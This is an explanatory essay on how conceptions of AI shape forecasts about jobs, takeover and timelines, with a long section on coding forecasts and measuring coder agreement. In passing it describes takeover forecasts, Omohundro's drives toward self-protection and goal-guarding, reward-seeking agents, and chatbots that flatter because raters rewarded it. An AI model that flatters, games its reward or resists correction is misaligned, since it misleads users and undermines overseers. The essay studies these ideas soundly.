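# How conceptions of AI shape forecasts of jobs, takeover risk and timelines

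## Four conceptions of AI and what it means for one to shape a forecast

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly ask what it will do to jobs, whether it could take power away from humanity, and when it will reach a stated level of ability. To answer, they need a conception of AI, meaning an idea of what AI is. Some picture a machine that copies what people do. Others picture an agent with its own goals, a tool that someone uses, or a process that searches for high scores. A conception differs from a prediction, which is a claim about what will happen. Forecasters often leave their conception unstated.

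Two forecasts from April 2025 suggest how much a forecast may depend on the forecaster's conception of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company hands its research over to its own AI systems. During 2027, those systems go from being mostly able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at every task. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They also expect profound effects, but over decades, because societies are slow to adopt new technologies.

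At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November they published their points of agreement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides thought AI systems would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability), but might still fail to book a flight correctly in 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. They also agreed that AI would work mostly as a tool until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that can learn, adapt and run on its own at least as well as the best humans.

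Kokotajlo's side saw present systems as early signs of strong AGI and thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that any lab could build it by scaling up today's models. They thought it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

Some of the shared short-term expectations have since proved too cautious, but the split remains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still hold that people and organizations set the speed of social change. In the same month, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded Kokotajlo's view that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down.

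Part of this gap, but only part, looks like a disagreement about what AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think it inaccurate to view it as a humanlike intelligence. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) is entirely about which goals future AIs will have. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology and society affect each other. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses. Only two directly concern what AI is or could be: that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. The other four concern the speed of progress and adoption, or what to do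 about risks that look speculative or distant.

### Four pictures of AI

The mimicry conception treats AI as an imitation of human abilities and measures it by how closely it matches people. It goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use those words, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. A forecaster adopts the mimicry conception by treating closeness to people as the thing that matters about AI, whereas someone can play the game without any view about what the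 machine is.

Machines can now win a version of Turing's imitation game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The two camps of 2025 continued to disagree despite these results, so their forecasts are unlikely to have depended on whether AI could pass for human in conversation.

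Machines can also be compared with humans by the work they can do. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) place this among many competing definitions of human-level AI and argue that all of them depend on assumptions, often unspoken, about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which leaves out much of what people do each day.

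The rational-agent conception judges AI by how well it chooses rather than by how closely it resembles humans. It defines AI as a system that represents the world and acts over time to reach goals. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, around this idea and introduced it with a grid of definitions. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such a grid sorts definitions by whether intelligence lies in thinking or in acting, and by whether the goal is to mimic humans or to meet a rational standard.

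| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Works through problems the way human minds do | Draws correct conclusions from what it knows |
| **Acting** | Does what people do, as in Turing's game | Chooses the action it expects to serve its goal best |

Russell and Norvig settled on acting rationally. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the rational, utility-directed agent began as an idealized model of human decision makers, which students of superintelligence then applied to machines. The humanlike and rational conceptions are therefore closer than the grid suggests.

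Drexler's own proposal belongs to the tool conception, in which AI is an instrument that does what its user directs and has no aims of its own. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and no single mind running them. The phrase "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who introduced the idea in 2011 and later used it to criticize the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

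*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions. A tool calculates from the data it has which action would maximize some quantity P, then explains the result to a user, including likely side effects and alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. If someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering and the calculation produces a plan to kill everyone, the tool displays the plan and a person can reject it.

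Karnofsky's everyday example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky accepted that an AGI built as an agent would be dangerous, but thought it unnecessary to build one that way. The usual reply is that people will do so anyway. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues this on the grounds that a system that acts without waiting for a human is often worth more than one that stops to ask.

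The optimizer conception treats AI as a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a measure, whether or not the measure captures what people wanted. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to gather resources, protect themselves and guard their goals against change unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that high intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Both wrote about agents, but their conception is distinct because it emphasizes the gap between the measure and what people wanted. This gap can arise without malice. If human raters reward answers that look harmless, training favors looking harmless, and what the system learns reflects the raters' blind spots.

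Omohundro and Bostrom used both ideas together, so the optimizer and the rational agent are easy to confuse. A heating controller might change a boiler's settings at random and keep any change that brings its sensor closer to 20 degrees. It is an optimizer because it searches for settings that score well, but it isn't a rational agent because it has no model of the house and doesn't plan ahead. If a lamp warms the sensor, the controller will settle on settings that leave the family cold, because it scores them only by the sensor reading.

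An agent can act on goals without maximizing anything. Kokotajlo describes a company that pursues profit but would switch to relief work if a disaster struck in plain view and people begged for help. The company doesn't donate steadily to disasters elsewhere, as it would if it were maximizing a weighted mix of profit and relief. It has goals and makes plans, but which goal it follows depends on its situation. Kokotajlo also allows for principles, such as honesty or keeping promises, that concern the act itself more than its results.

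This contrasts with the standard formal model of an agent, expected utility maximization, in which the agent picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. Kokotajlo concedes that with enough ingenuity one can fit this formula to almost any behavior, including the company's. So the objection is to what the formula leads people to imagine, not to the mathematics.

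### Mixtures and misfits

In practice, forecasters mix these conceptions. Karnofsky's tool contains an optimizer, since it first finds the action that maximizes P. Early in *AI 2027*, a model trained on internet text can imitate any author, while the coding systems of 2025 work like employees and increasingly resemble autonomous agents. Those who fear agents in the longer term agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would mostly be a tool until then. A forecaster can sensibly use one conception for next year's job market and another for the risk of takeover in ten years.

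People who sign the same forecast may also hold different conceptions of AI. In Kokotajlo's companion document to *AI 2027*, three of the scenario's authors estimated the probability that the pursuit of reward would feature prominently in the behavior of Agent-3, one of its advanced systems. An agent that behaves this way is about as close as an agent comes to the optimizer conception. Kokotajlo put the probability at 50%, Eli Lifland at 20% and Thomas Larsen at 5%.

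The mathematics of a system does not determine how a person sees it, either. Hawley, who trained as a computational astrophysicist, had written many programs that approach a solution step by step and never thought of them as learning. But when a small neural network learned binary addition, using what Hawley regards as closely related techniques, Hawley felt a sense of having created a tiny agent.

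Some views fit none of the four conceptions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others regard large language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries, that gives people access to what others have already worked out. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how intelligent a model is or what goals it has. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AGI also fits awkwardly, because they treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment.

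### What "shape" can mean

People tend to combine a conception of AI and a prediction about it in one sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor are unusually open about doing this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where they write that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Somebody could accept the conception that AI is a tool without the prediction that it will still be one in 2040, or the prediction without the conception.

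Predictions can also shift by years while the conception stays the same. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI (the year by which it was as likely as not to have arrived) was 2028. By the Asterisk statement seven months later, it was 2030. A year after that, Patel reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo was worried about AIs with the wrong goals at both the start and the end of this period.

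Patel's other guest, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, gave a chance of around 20% that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil says there is little evidence for a feedback loop in which AIs keep speeding up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. Two people with the same conception of AI could disagree about this, because the dispute is about how research works.

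The weakest claim about how a conception shapes a forecast is that the two are associated, meaning that people who hold the conception tend to reach the conclusion. Researchers can establish this by counting, and at least one survey has sorted AI experts into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. No known study has coded all four conceptions against conclusions about jobs, takeover and timelines together. The nearest evidence contrasts tool with agent, or identifies where opposing arguments diverge. An association also doesn't show whether the conception led to the forecast or the forecast led to the conception. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a tight bundle in which assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions reinforce one another. If they are right, somebody might call AI a tool because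 they already expected slow change.

A stronger, causal claim is that the same person would have made a different forecast if they had pictured AI differently. Kokotajlo makes roughly this kind of claim about the expected utility model, saying that in practice it encourages people to think of agents as pursuing long-term goals with no principles to restrain them. This is plausible, but Kokotajlo doesn't test it. Researchers could do so by giving comparable people different descriptions of the same system and comparing their forecasts.

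The remaining sense concerns justification, where the conception is a premise without which the argument fails. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, for instance, applies only to systems that plan in pursuit of goals. To test for this dependence, one removes the premise and checks whether the conclusion still follows, regardless of how the forecaster came to believe it.

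Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow economic change mostly holds without their conception of AI as normal technology, because it depends on the time organizations need to adapt. A hospital's procurement process, for example, will delay an agent much as it would a tool. Kokotajlo's side would answer that sufficiently capable agents could do the adapting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety depends more on their conception. They argue that viewing AI as normal technology leads to fundamentally different conclusions about reducing risk than viewing it as humanlike.

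A conception of AI can influence a forecast without being part of its justification. The word "agent", for example, may alarm a reader who never uses it as a premise. It is also possible for a conception to justify a forecast it didn't influence, since a forecaster may arrive at a number by instinct and add the argument about goals afterwards.

### Jobs, takeover and timelines

Forecasts about jobs concern which work AI will do, how quickly, and what will remain for people. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, although the jobs of the future will be radically different. Narayanan and Kapoor regard their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. A person's conception of AI may therefore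 strongly shape their forecast about safety but barely affect their forecast about employment.

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity against people's wishes. Kokotajlo's warning about misaligned AIs in charge is a takeover forecast. Whether AI is seen as a tool or an agent matters most obviously for forecasts of this kind. If AI is a tool without aims, it has no reason to seek power for itself, and the danger lies mainly with whoever is using it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that even a safe tool can be misused.

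A timeline gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for a stated milestone. The choice of milestone can matter as much as the date. According to Patel, Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also expects that within a year AIs will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. "Full automation" compares AI with the whole range of human work, much as Nilsson's employment test did. A forecaster who instead asks when AI will be able to run AI research by itself is trying to date the start of a feedback loop, and may give a much earlier date while agreeing with Erdil about near-term capabilities.

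## How to identify the conception of AI in a forecast

Most forecasters never say what they take AI to be, so readers have to infer it from how they write. One reader's inference is weak evidence by itself, because someone who expects every takeover warning to treat AI as an agent will probably read it that way. Content analysis partly addresses this problem. Researchers sort texts into defined categories by written rules, so that other people can repeat the sorting and check whether they get the same result.

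*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) quotes a standard statement of the goal: to make "replicable and valid inferences from texts". These two requirements can conflict. Anyone can repeat a count of the word "agent", but the count would include a forecaster who writes that AI is not an agent. Careful reading avoids that mistake but leaves more room for readers to disagree.

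### Choosing the texts and the unit

The choice of texts limits whose conceptions a study can find. Researchers have used podcasts, to follow experts' chains of reasoning, and policy papers about the future of work. A collection of written forecasts will mostly cover people who write at length in English. Forecasters who give only a number, such as most survey respondents, may picture AI quite differently, but they leave no text to analyze. It helps to settle the list of texts before reading them for conceptions, and to include only one text per forecaster, because a few prolific writers can otherwise dominate the count.

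*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyzes 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 from 2021 and 27 from 2023. Even a collection this large has gaps. The paper acknowledges that finding interviewees through public attendee lists for LinkedIn events favors people who network online, that verified accounts don't represent social media as a whole, and that its English-language material leans heavily toward the United States.

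The researcher then chooses a unit, the stretch of text to which coders assign one set of codes. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) treats each news article as one unit, on the assumption that it represents the story its author wants to tell. A single unit would work badly for *AI 2027*, whose picture of AI changes as the story goes on. Anthis and colleagues used smaller pieces, analyzing only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "chatbot", which came to about 84 words per newspaper article, out of an average of 789.

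A single claim is often too short to show which conception of AI a forecast uses. Karnofsky's description of a tool, for example, could be describing an optimizer until he says that a person decides what to do with the output. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a study of Chinese digital painters, coded "meaning units", such as one response or one coherent account of how somebody works. The nearest equivalent in a forecast is a passage of a paragraph or two in which the author makes one point about AI. Coders should code each passage separately, because they can combine those codes to describe the whole document but can't recover them from a single code for the document. They should also record whether a passage concerns present or future AI, because the conception may differ between the two.

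### Writing the codebook

Five features of a forecast's wording can point to its conception of AI: the verbs the writer uses for AI, what they compare it with, how they measure its progress, who they say acts, and what they say goes wrong. Researchers already use signs like these. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers searched interview transcripts for action verbs and words that express will, such as "want" and "decide", then wrote decision rules based on what they found. In the study of painters, researchers marked every passage in which someone assigned a task or responsibility to AI, themselves, clients or platforms.

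| Sign | Mimicry | Rational agent | Tool | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbs** | AI imitates, matches, passes for | AI wants, plans, decides | People use, run or apply AI | AI searches, maximizes, exploits |
| **Comparison** | A mirror, a parrot, a stand-in for a worker | A rival, a colleague with its own aims | A calculator, an engine, electricity | Evolution, a thermostat |
| **Measure of progress** | Share of human tasks done as well as people do them | Range of goals it can reach unaided | What users get done with it | Score on a stated measure |
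| **Who acts** | AI, in a person's role | AI, on its own account | The user or the company | The training process |
| **What goes wrong** | Poor copies, or people fooled by good ones | Its goals conflict with people's | Misuse, breakdown, overreliance | The score rises and the intended result doesn't |

Nobody has tested these signs together, so a pilot on a few dozen passages should come before full coding. A single verb is weak evidence, since people say that a printer "wants" paper without believing it has desires. A reasonable rule is to require two signs or one explicit statement before assigning a conception. If a writer explicitly calls AI a tool and later says that it "decides", coders should go by the explicit statement. They should also ignore views that an author describes only to reject, and they may assign two conceptions to one passage.

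Comparisons can mislead, although they look like the easiest sign to use. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and why it fits. They collected 11,790 usable answers over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Software grouped about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters by similarity of meaning, which the researchers discussed and merged into 20 dominant metaphors. The software then matched leftover answers to these metaphors where they were close enough, but about a tenth of all answers still fitted none. The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at 10% each. Another 4% likened AI to a mirror and 0.5% to a thief.

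People's reasons for choosing a comparison often changed what it meant. Those who chose a genie were mostly thinking of its powers, rather than the old worry that it would grant wishes too literally. One person compared AI to a dog, explaining that you "reward it for doing good things". Cheng and colleagues classified this as "animal", but the explanation is closer to the optimizer conception. When a writer gives a reason for a comparison, coders should therefore classify the comparison by that reason.

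Cheng and colleagues also measured how humanlike each metaphor was. They hid the word for AI in a sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there:

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

P is the probability of each pronoun, and a score above zero counts as humanlike. The teacher metaphor counts as humanlike because "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher". By this measure, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% over the study period. However, the score can't separate the mimicry conception from the rational-agent conception. Metaphors of a god or a thief, which have aims of their own, scored as humanlike more often than metaphors of a mirror, which is a plain image of imitation.

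The metaphors were somewhat related to people's attitudes. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and the qualities they implied raised this to 21%. But trust in AI isn't a forecast about it, and the study couldn't determine what caused what. Answering the metaphor question first may also have influenced the later answers.

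To find the measure of progress, coders need to look at how a forecaster defines the milestone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compared definitions of AGI by asking, for example, whether the machine must handle physical tasks, how general it has to be, whether to test it alone or among others, and whether the process matters or only the result. They read the definitions closely but didn't use coders or count answers, so they can show which choices exist but not how common each is.

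Some definitions of AGI don't reveal a conception of AI. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and co-authors published in 2023, is based only on what a system can accomplish, not how it works, so a tool, an agent or an optimizer could qualify. A forecaster who uses this milestone predicts a level of performance without saying what AI is, so the right code is "unstated".

Other definitions require the forecaster to assume more. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the assumption behind this definition the instrumentality thesis. It holds that intelligence is a means to whatever goals an agent has, and that judging which goals are worth having is a separate matter. They point out that intelligence could equally include the ability to question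 goals. A forecaster who uses Legg and Hutter's definition also adopts the rational-agent conception, perhaps without noticing.

A forecast's conception of AI can be less obvious. In Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test", a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rightly class this as a measure of economic value. It is also a sign of the rational-agent conception, because a machine could hardly pass without pursuing an aim for months.

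Coders working with news or everyday talk may be unable to find all four conceptions. Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates, about how people build AI, what kind of mind it has, and whether to slow it down. In the debate about its mind, people mostly placed AI on a single line from tool to humanlike coworker, although earlier researchers had distinguished several kinds of autonomy. The coworker end of that line combines mimicry and agency. It also excludes people like Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI lab, who denied that AI had any subjectivity and described "10 million different personalities" that probably shared no overarching goal.

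### Circular coding

Suppose a researcher classifies a forecast under the rational-agent conception whenever it includes the claim that AI will seek power, and then finds that forecasts in this group nearly always predict a takeover. This correlation isn't evidence that the conception shaped the forecasts, because the same claim was used to identify both the conception and the prediction. The correlation would be just as strong if conceptions of AI had no influence on forecasts.

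Intelligence testing has a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall a complaint from 1923 that intelligence is simply what the tests test. If researchers can check an intelligence test only against other intelligence tests, all of the tests could be measuring something other than intelligence.

Coders can make the same mistake with forecasts about jobs and timelines. They might read "AI will match people at every job by 2035" as the mimicry conception when it is a timeline, or "People will stay in control" as the tool conception when it is a forecast about takeover. The last row of the table needs the most care because what a writer says will go wrong is often the conclusion being studied. Coders can safely use failures that aren't part of that conclusion, such as a chatbot that flatters people because its raters rewarded flattery.

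To keep a forecast's predictions from influencing how its conception of AI is coded, one person first cuts every prediction about jobs, takeover or dates from the text, along with the title and the author's name. People who haven't seen the full text then code the conception from what remains, while a separate group codes the predictions. Some forecasts will have almost no text left, and coders mark their conception as "unstated", even if it seemed obvious before the cuts.

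Even with the names removed, anyone who follows the field may recognize Kokotajlo's prose, and a language model may have been trained on the original text. A single sentence can also contain both a conception and a conclusion, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is normal technology. To check the cut text, the researcher can ask a few people to guess each author's conclusion and underline the words that gave it away. Any predictions they underline should have been cut, but if they underline descriptions of AI, they may have found the link between conception and conclusion that the researcher is looking for.

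### Three passages

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with humans and measures progress by human work, which are two signs of the mimicry conception. "Highly autonomous" suggests an agent, but a system can run by itself without having goals, and the definition doesn't mention any. Under the two-sign rule, the passage counts as mimicry. A second coder who gave more weight to "autonomous" might reasonably call it mixed.

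Sergio, one of the professionals whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2023, dismissed talk of AI coworkers as "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim, "at least so far and at least maybe in the future", and added, "But to me, it's still a tool." The words about the future are a prediction, so the editor removes them. The remaining text says outright that AI is a tool, so it is coded as "tool". If the editor had left the prediction in, it could have helped to show that people who see AI as a tool expect it to remain one.

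Raymond, interviewed in 2021, mocked the idea of inventing something "more powerful than we are" and then enslaving it: "That's going to work out well." The quoted sentence is a sarcastic forecast of conflict, so a coder has to exclude it. The comparison with slavery can stay, and it makes sense only if AI has a will that someone could override. That points to a rational agent, but it is only one sign, so a strict coder would write "unclear". Elsewhere in the interview, Raymond also argued for AI that is smart enough to refuse harmful orders. A coder who treats the whole interview as one unit could count that as a second sign and might reach a different answer, but one who codes each passage separately could not.

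### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Since disagreements like these are normal, at least two people should code the same texts separately. Suppose they sort 100 forecasts into "agent" and "other" and get these results:

| | Coder B: agent | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: agent** | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| **Coder A: other** | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| **Total** | 38 | 62 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 forecasts, or 80%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Coder A uses "agent" 42% of the time and coder B 38%. If both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would both say "agent" for 0.42 × 0.38 = 16% of the forecasts and both say "other" for 0.58 × 0.62 = 36%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

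κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a common scale on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", but acknowledges that such bands are arbitrary. On a stricter scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, 0.58 would be weak. With only 100 forecasts, kappa also has a sampling margin of roughly 0.16 either way.

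With an agreement score of 0.58, a researcher can say that two people using this codebook largely agree, and can describe the collection roughly. The label on any particular forecast remains uncertain, because the coders disagreed on one in five. If the researcher then finds only a weak link between conceptions and forecasts, random coding errors may have made the link look weaker than it is.

The most useful next step is to read the 20 forecasts on which the coders disagreed. If coder A kept marking "autonomous" software as an agent and coder B didn't, the codebook needs a rule for such software. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases to a task on which their three human coders had barely agreed. Agreement then rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders.

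Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two coders classify 100 forecasts. They agree that 5 are "agent" and 85 are "other", but disagree on the remaining 10, with each coder choosing "agent" for five of them. They agree on 90% of the forecasts, but kappa is only 0.44, because two people who nearly always choose "other" will agree most of the time by chance. The optimizer conception may well be this rare. When chance agreement is lower, kappa can be fairly high even if percentage agreement is modest. In *Why That Robot?* (2026), two coders agreed on only 78% of responses but reached a kappa of 0.66, which implies chance agreement of about 35%. It makes sense to report both figures, as *Assessing human–nature connection* does, because the percentage can overstate agreement and kappa can understate it.

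The kappa calculation assumes that the units are independent, the categories don't overlap, and the coders work separately. Ten passages from one essay aren't independent, and a passage that mixes two conceptions belongs to two categories. The simplest way to handle overlap is to make each conception a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa. Coders should finish coding before they discuss anything, since agreement they reach by talking shows little about how well the written rules work.

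Two coders can agree and both be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five language models apply a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI system. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. For several codes, the people agreed fairly well with one another but the expert preferred the models' choices, apparently because the people all applied those codes too sparingly. Two coders from the same side of the AI debate could also make the same mistakes, so it would be wise to recruit from both sides.

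Some researchers reject this kind of test. Anthis coded all 57 interviews alone, producing 841 initial codes, and the study warns that requiring agreement between coders can impose the wrong standards on interpretive work. That objection is fair when the aim is to discover which categories people use. But agreement is needed to test whether a conception goes with a forecast, because a single coder's expectations could produce the link.

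### Reporting mixed and unclear cases

The published results should give separate counts for clear, mixed and unstated conceptions, and for texts on which the coders disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category may raise agreement while making the results less accurate. They suggest giving a range instead, by counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If the 20 disputed forecasts in the example are the ambiguous ones, the agent conception appears in between 30% and 50% of the collection.

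A conclusion that holds at both ends of the range doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the doubtful cases. But the range will be too narrow if some of the 80 forecasts the coders agreed on were also ambiguous and the coders happened to read them the same way.

### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of passages in the time a person needs for a few dozen. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task, and coded the same texts themselves. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their agreement (alpha) averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the human coders' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The same texts tended to be difficult for both models and people. The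 three human coders had no training or practice round, so a well-prepared team would probably agree more.

Liu and colleagues did train their coders, and the models did poorly by the usual standard of agreement with people. The study measured agreement between two sets of codes for a message by dividing the number of shared codes by the number that appeared in either set. Agreement averaged 0.52 among the people but only 0.30 between the models and the people. Yet when the expert compared a person's coding with a model's and preferred one, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The choice of model mattered more. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 58.8% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 37.3%. One expert made all the comparisons, and another might have judged differently.

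For 15 of the codes, the expert clearly favored the people. These codes depended on intentions that the teachers had implied but not stated, and a forecast's conception of AI can be implied in a similar way. Models can probably be trusted to identify plainer signs, such as verbs and comparisons, but it is riskier to let them decide that a writer who never mentions agents has one in mind. Stronger models have come out since, and they may be reliable on more of these judgments.

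Models may also be biased when the subject is AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when only the job's title was changed to an AI-related one. They didn't test how models code forecasts, but their result is a reason to compare model and human codes separately for hopeful and alarmed forecasts.

Using several models doesn't remove the problem, because they can share a bias. According to *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025), models agree more with one another than with human coders, and choosing the most accurate model doesn't reduce the bias. Even when all five models in Liu and colleagues' study assigned a code, the human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time.

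A researcher who tries many models and prompts can also end up selecting a combination for the answer it gives. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that at least one combination leads to a wrong research conclusion 96.3% of the time, or 66.5% with top models only. It is safer to choose the model and prompt using a pilot sample, before anyone compares conceptions with forecasts.

*TACT* (2026) describes one routine for coding the texts. Three models from different families code every text separately, and each must give a reason, citing the relevant words, before picking a code. The models can't add codes, but they can flag a text that fits none of them or has something wrong with it. People should still code a random sample, and Nakamura and colleagues advise them to also review the texts on which the models disagree.

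Researchers should also check how often a coder leaves a message without any code. In Liu and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4o left 40.7% of the messages uncoded, compared with 2.2% for the human coders. With a gap that large, the choice of coder could determine whether a study reports that most forecasters reveal a conception of AI or that many don't.

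## How the conception enters a forecast about jobs

To get from what AI can do to how many people will have jobs, a forecaster has to estimate which tasks machines can do, which of those tasks employers will automate, how much more customers will buy if the product gets cheaper, and what new work will appear for people. Forecasters rarely have good data on all of this, so they tend to fill the gaps with assumptions drawn from their conception of AI.

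### From capability to employment

Someone with the mimicry conception judges a machine by comparing its work with a person's. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes one such test, GDPval. OpenAI's economists chose 44 occupations, and experienced professionals wrote and graded 1,320 tasks based on the most time-consuming activities in those occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than human work 83% of the time. This is good evidence about tasks, but a professional had already chosen and written out each one, which is part of the work in many jobs.

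Forecasters who think of AI as a tool ask how much time it saves the person using it, so they never predict that a job will be done without a person. Those who think of AI as an agent ask whether it can find out what needs doing, do it and cope when something goes wrong, which nearly describes a whole job.

On the optimizer conception, AI will take over work with measurable results first, even if that work is highly skilled. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, observes that managers like to automate one known task at a time, partly because the improvement is "easily measurable". That point is about managers, but measurable results also help an optimizer learn. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can train AI on programming and employers can see what they are paying for. Comforting a patient has no such test for developers to train on or employers to check.

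The next step in the forecast is to compare costs. Top American lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, and Tawil notes that an AI system can work around the clock without health insurance or payroll taxes. Comparing the system's price with a person's wage assumes that the system replaces the person. If AI is a tool, the employer still pays whoever uses it and gains only the time saved. Some obstacles to adopting AI have little to do with what AI is, such as customers' preference for dealing with a human and licensing rules that protect professionals.

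The nature of AI matters even less for demand. Brynjolfsson writes that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, yet the number of pilots grew because so many more people flew. In Tawil's opposite example, one employee oversees four checkout kiosks that replaced four cashiers, and employment falls because shoppers don't buy four times as many groceries. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs to know how much more travelers and shoppers will buy.

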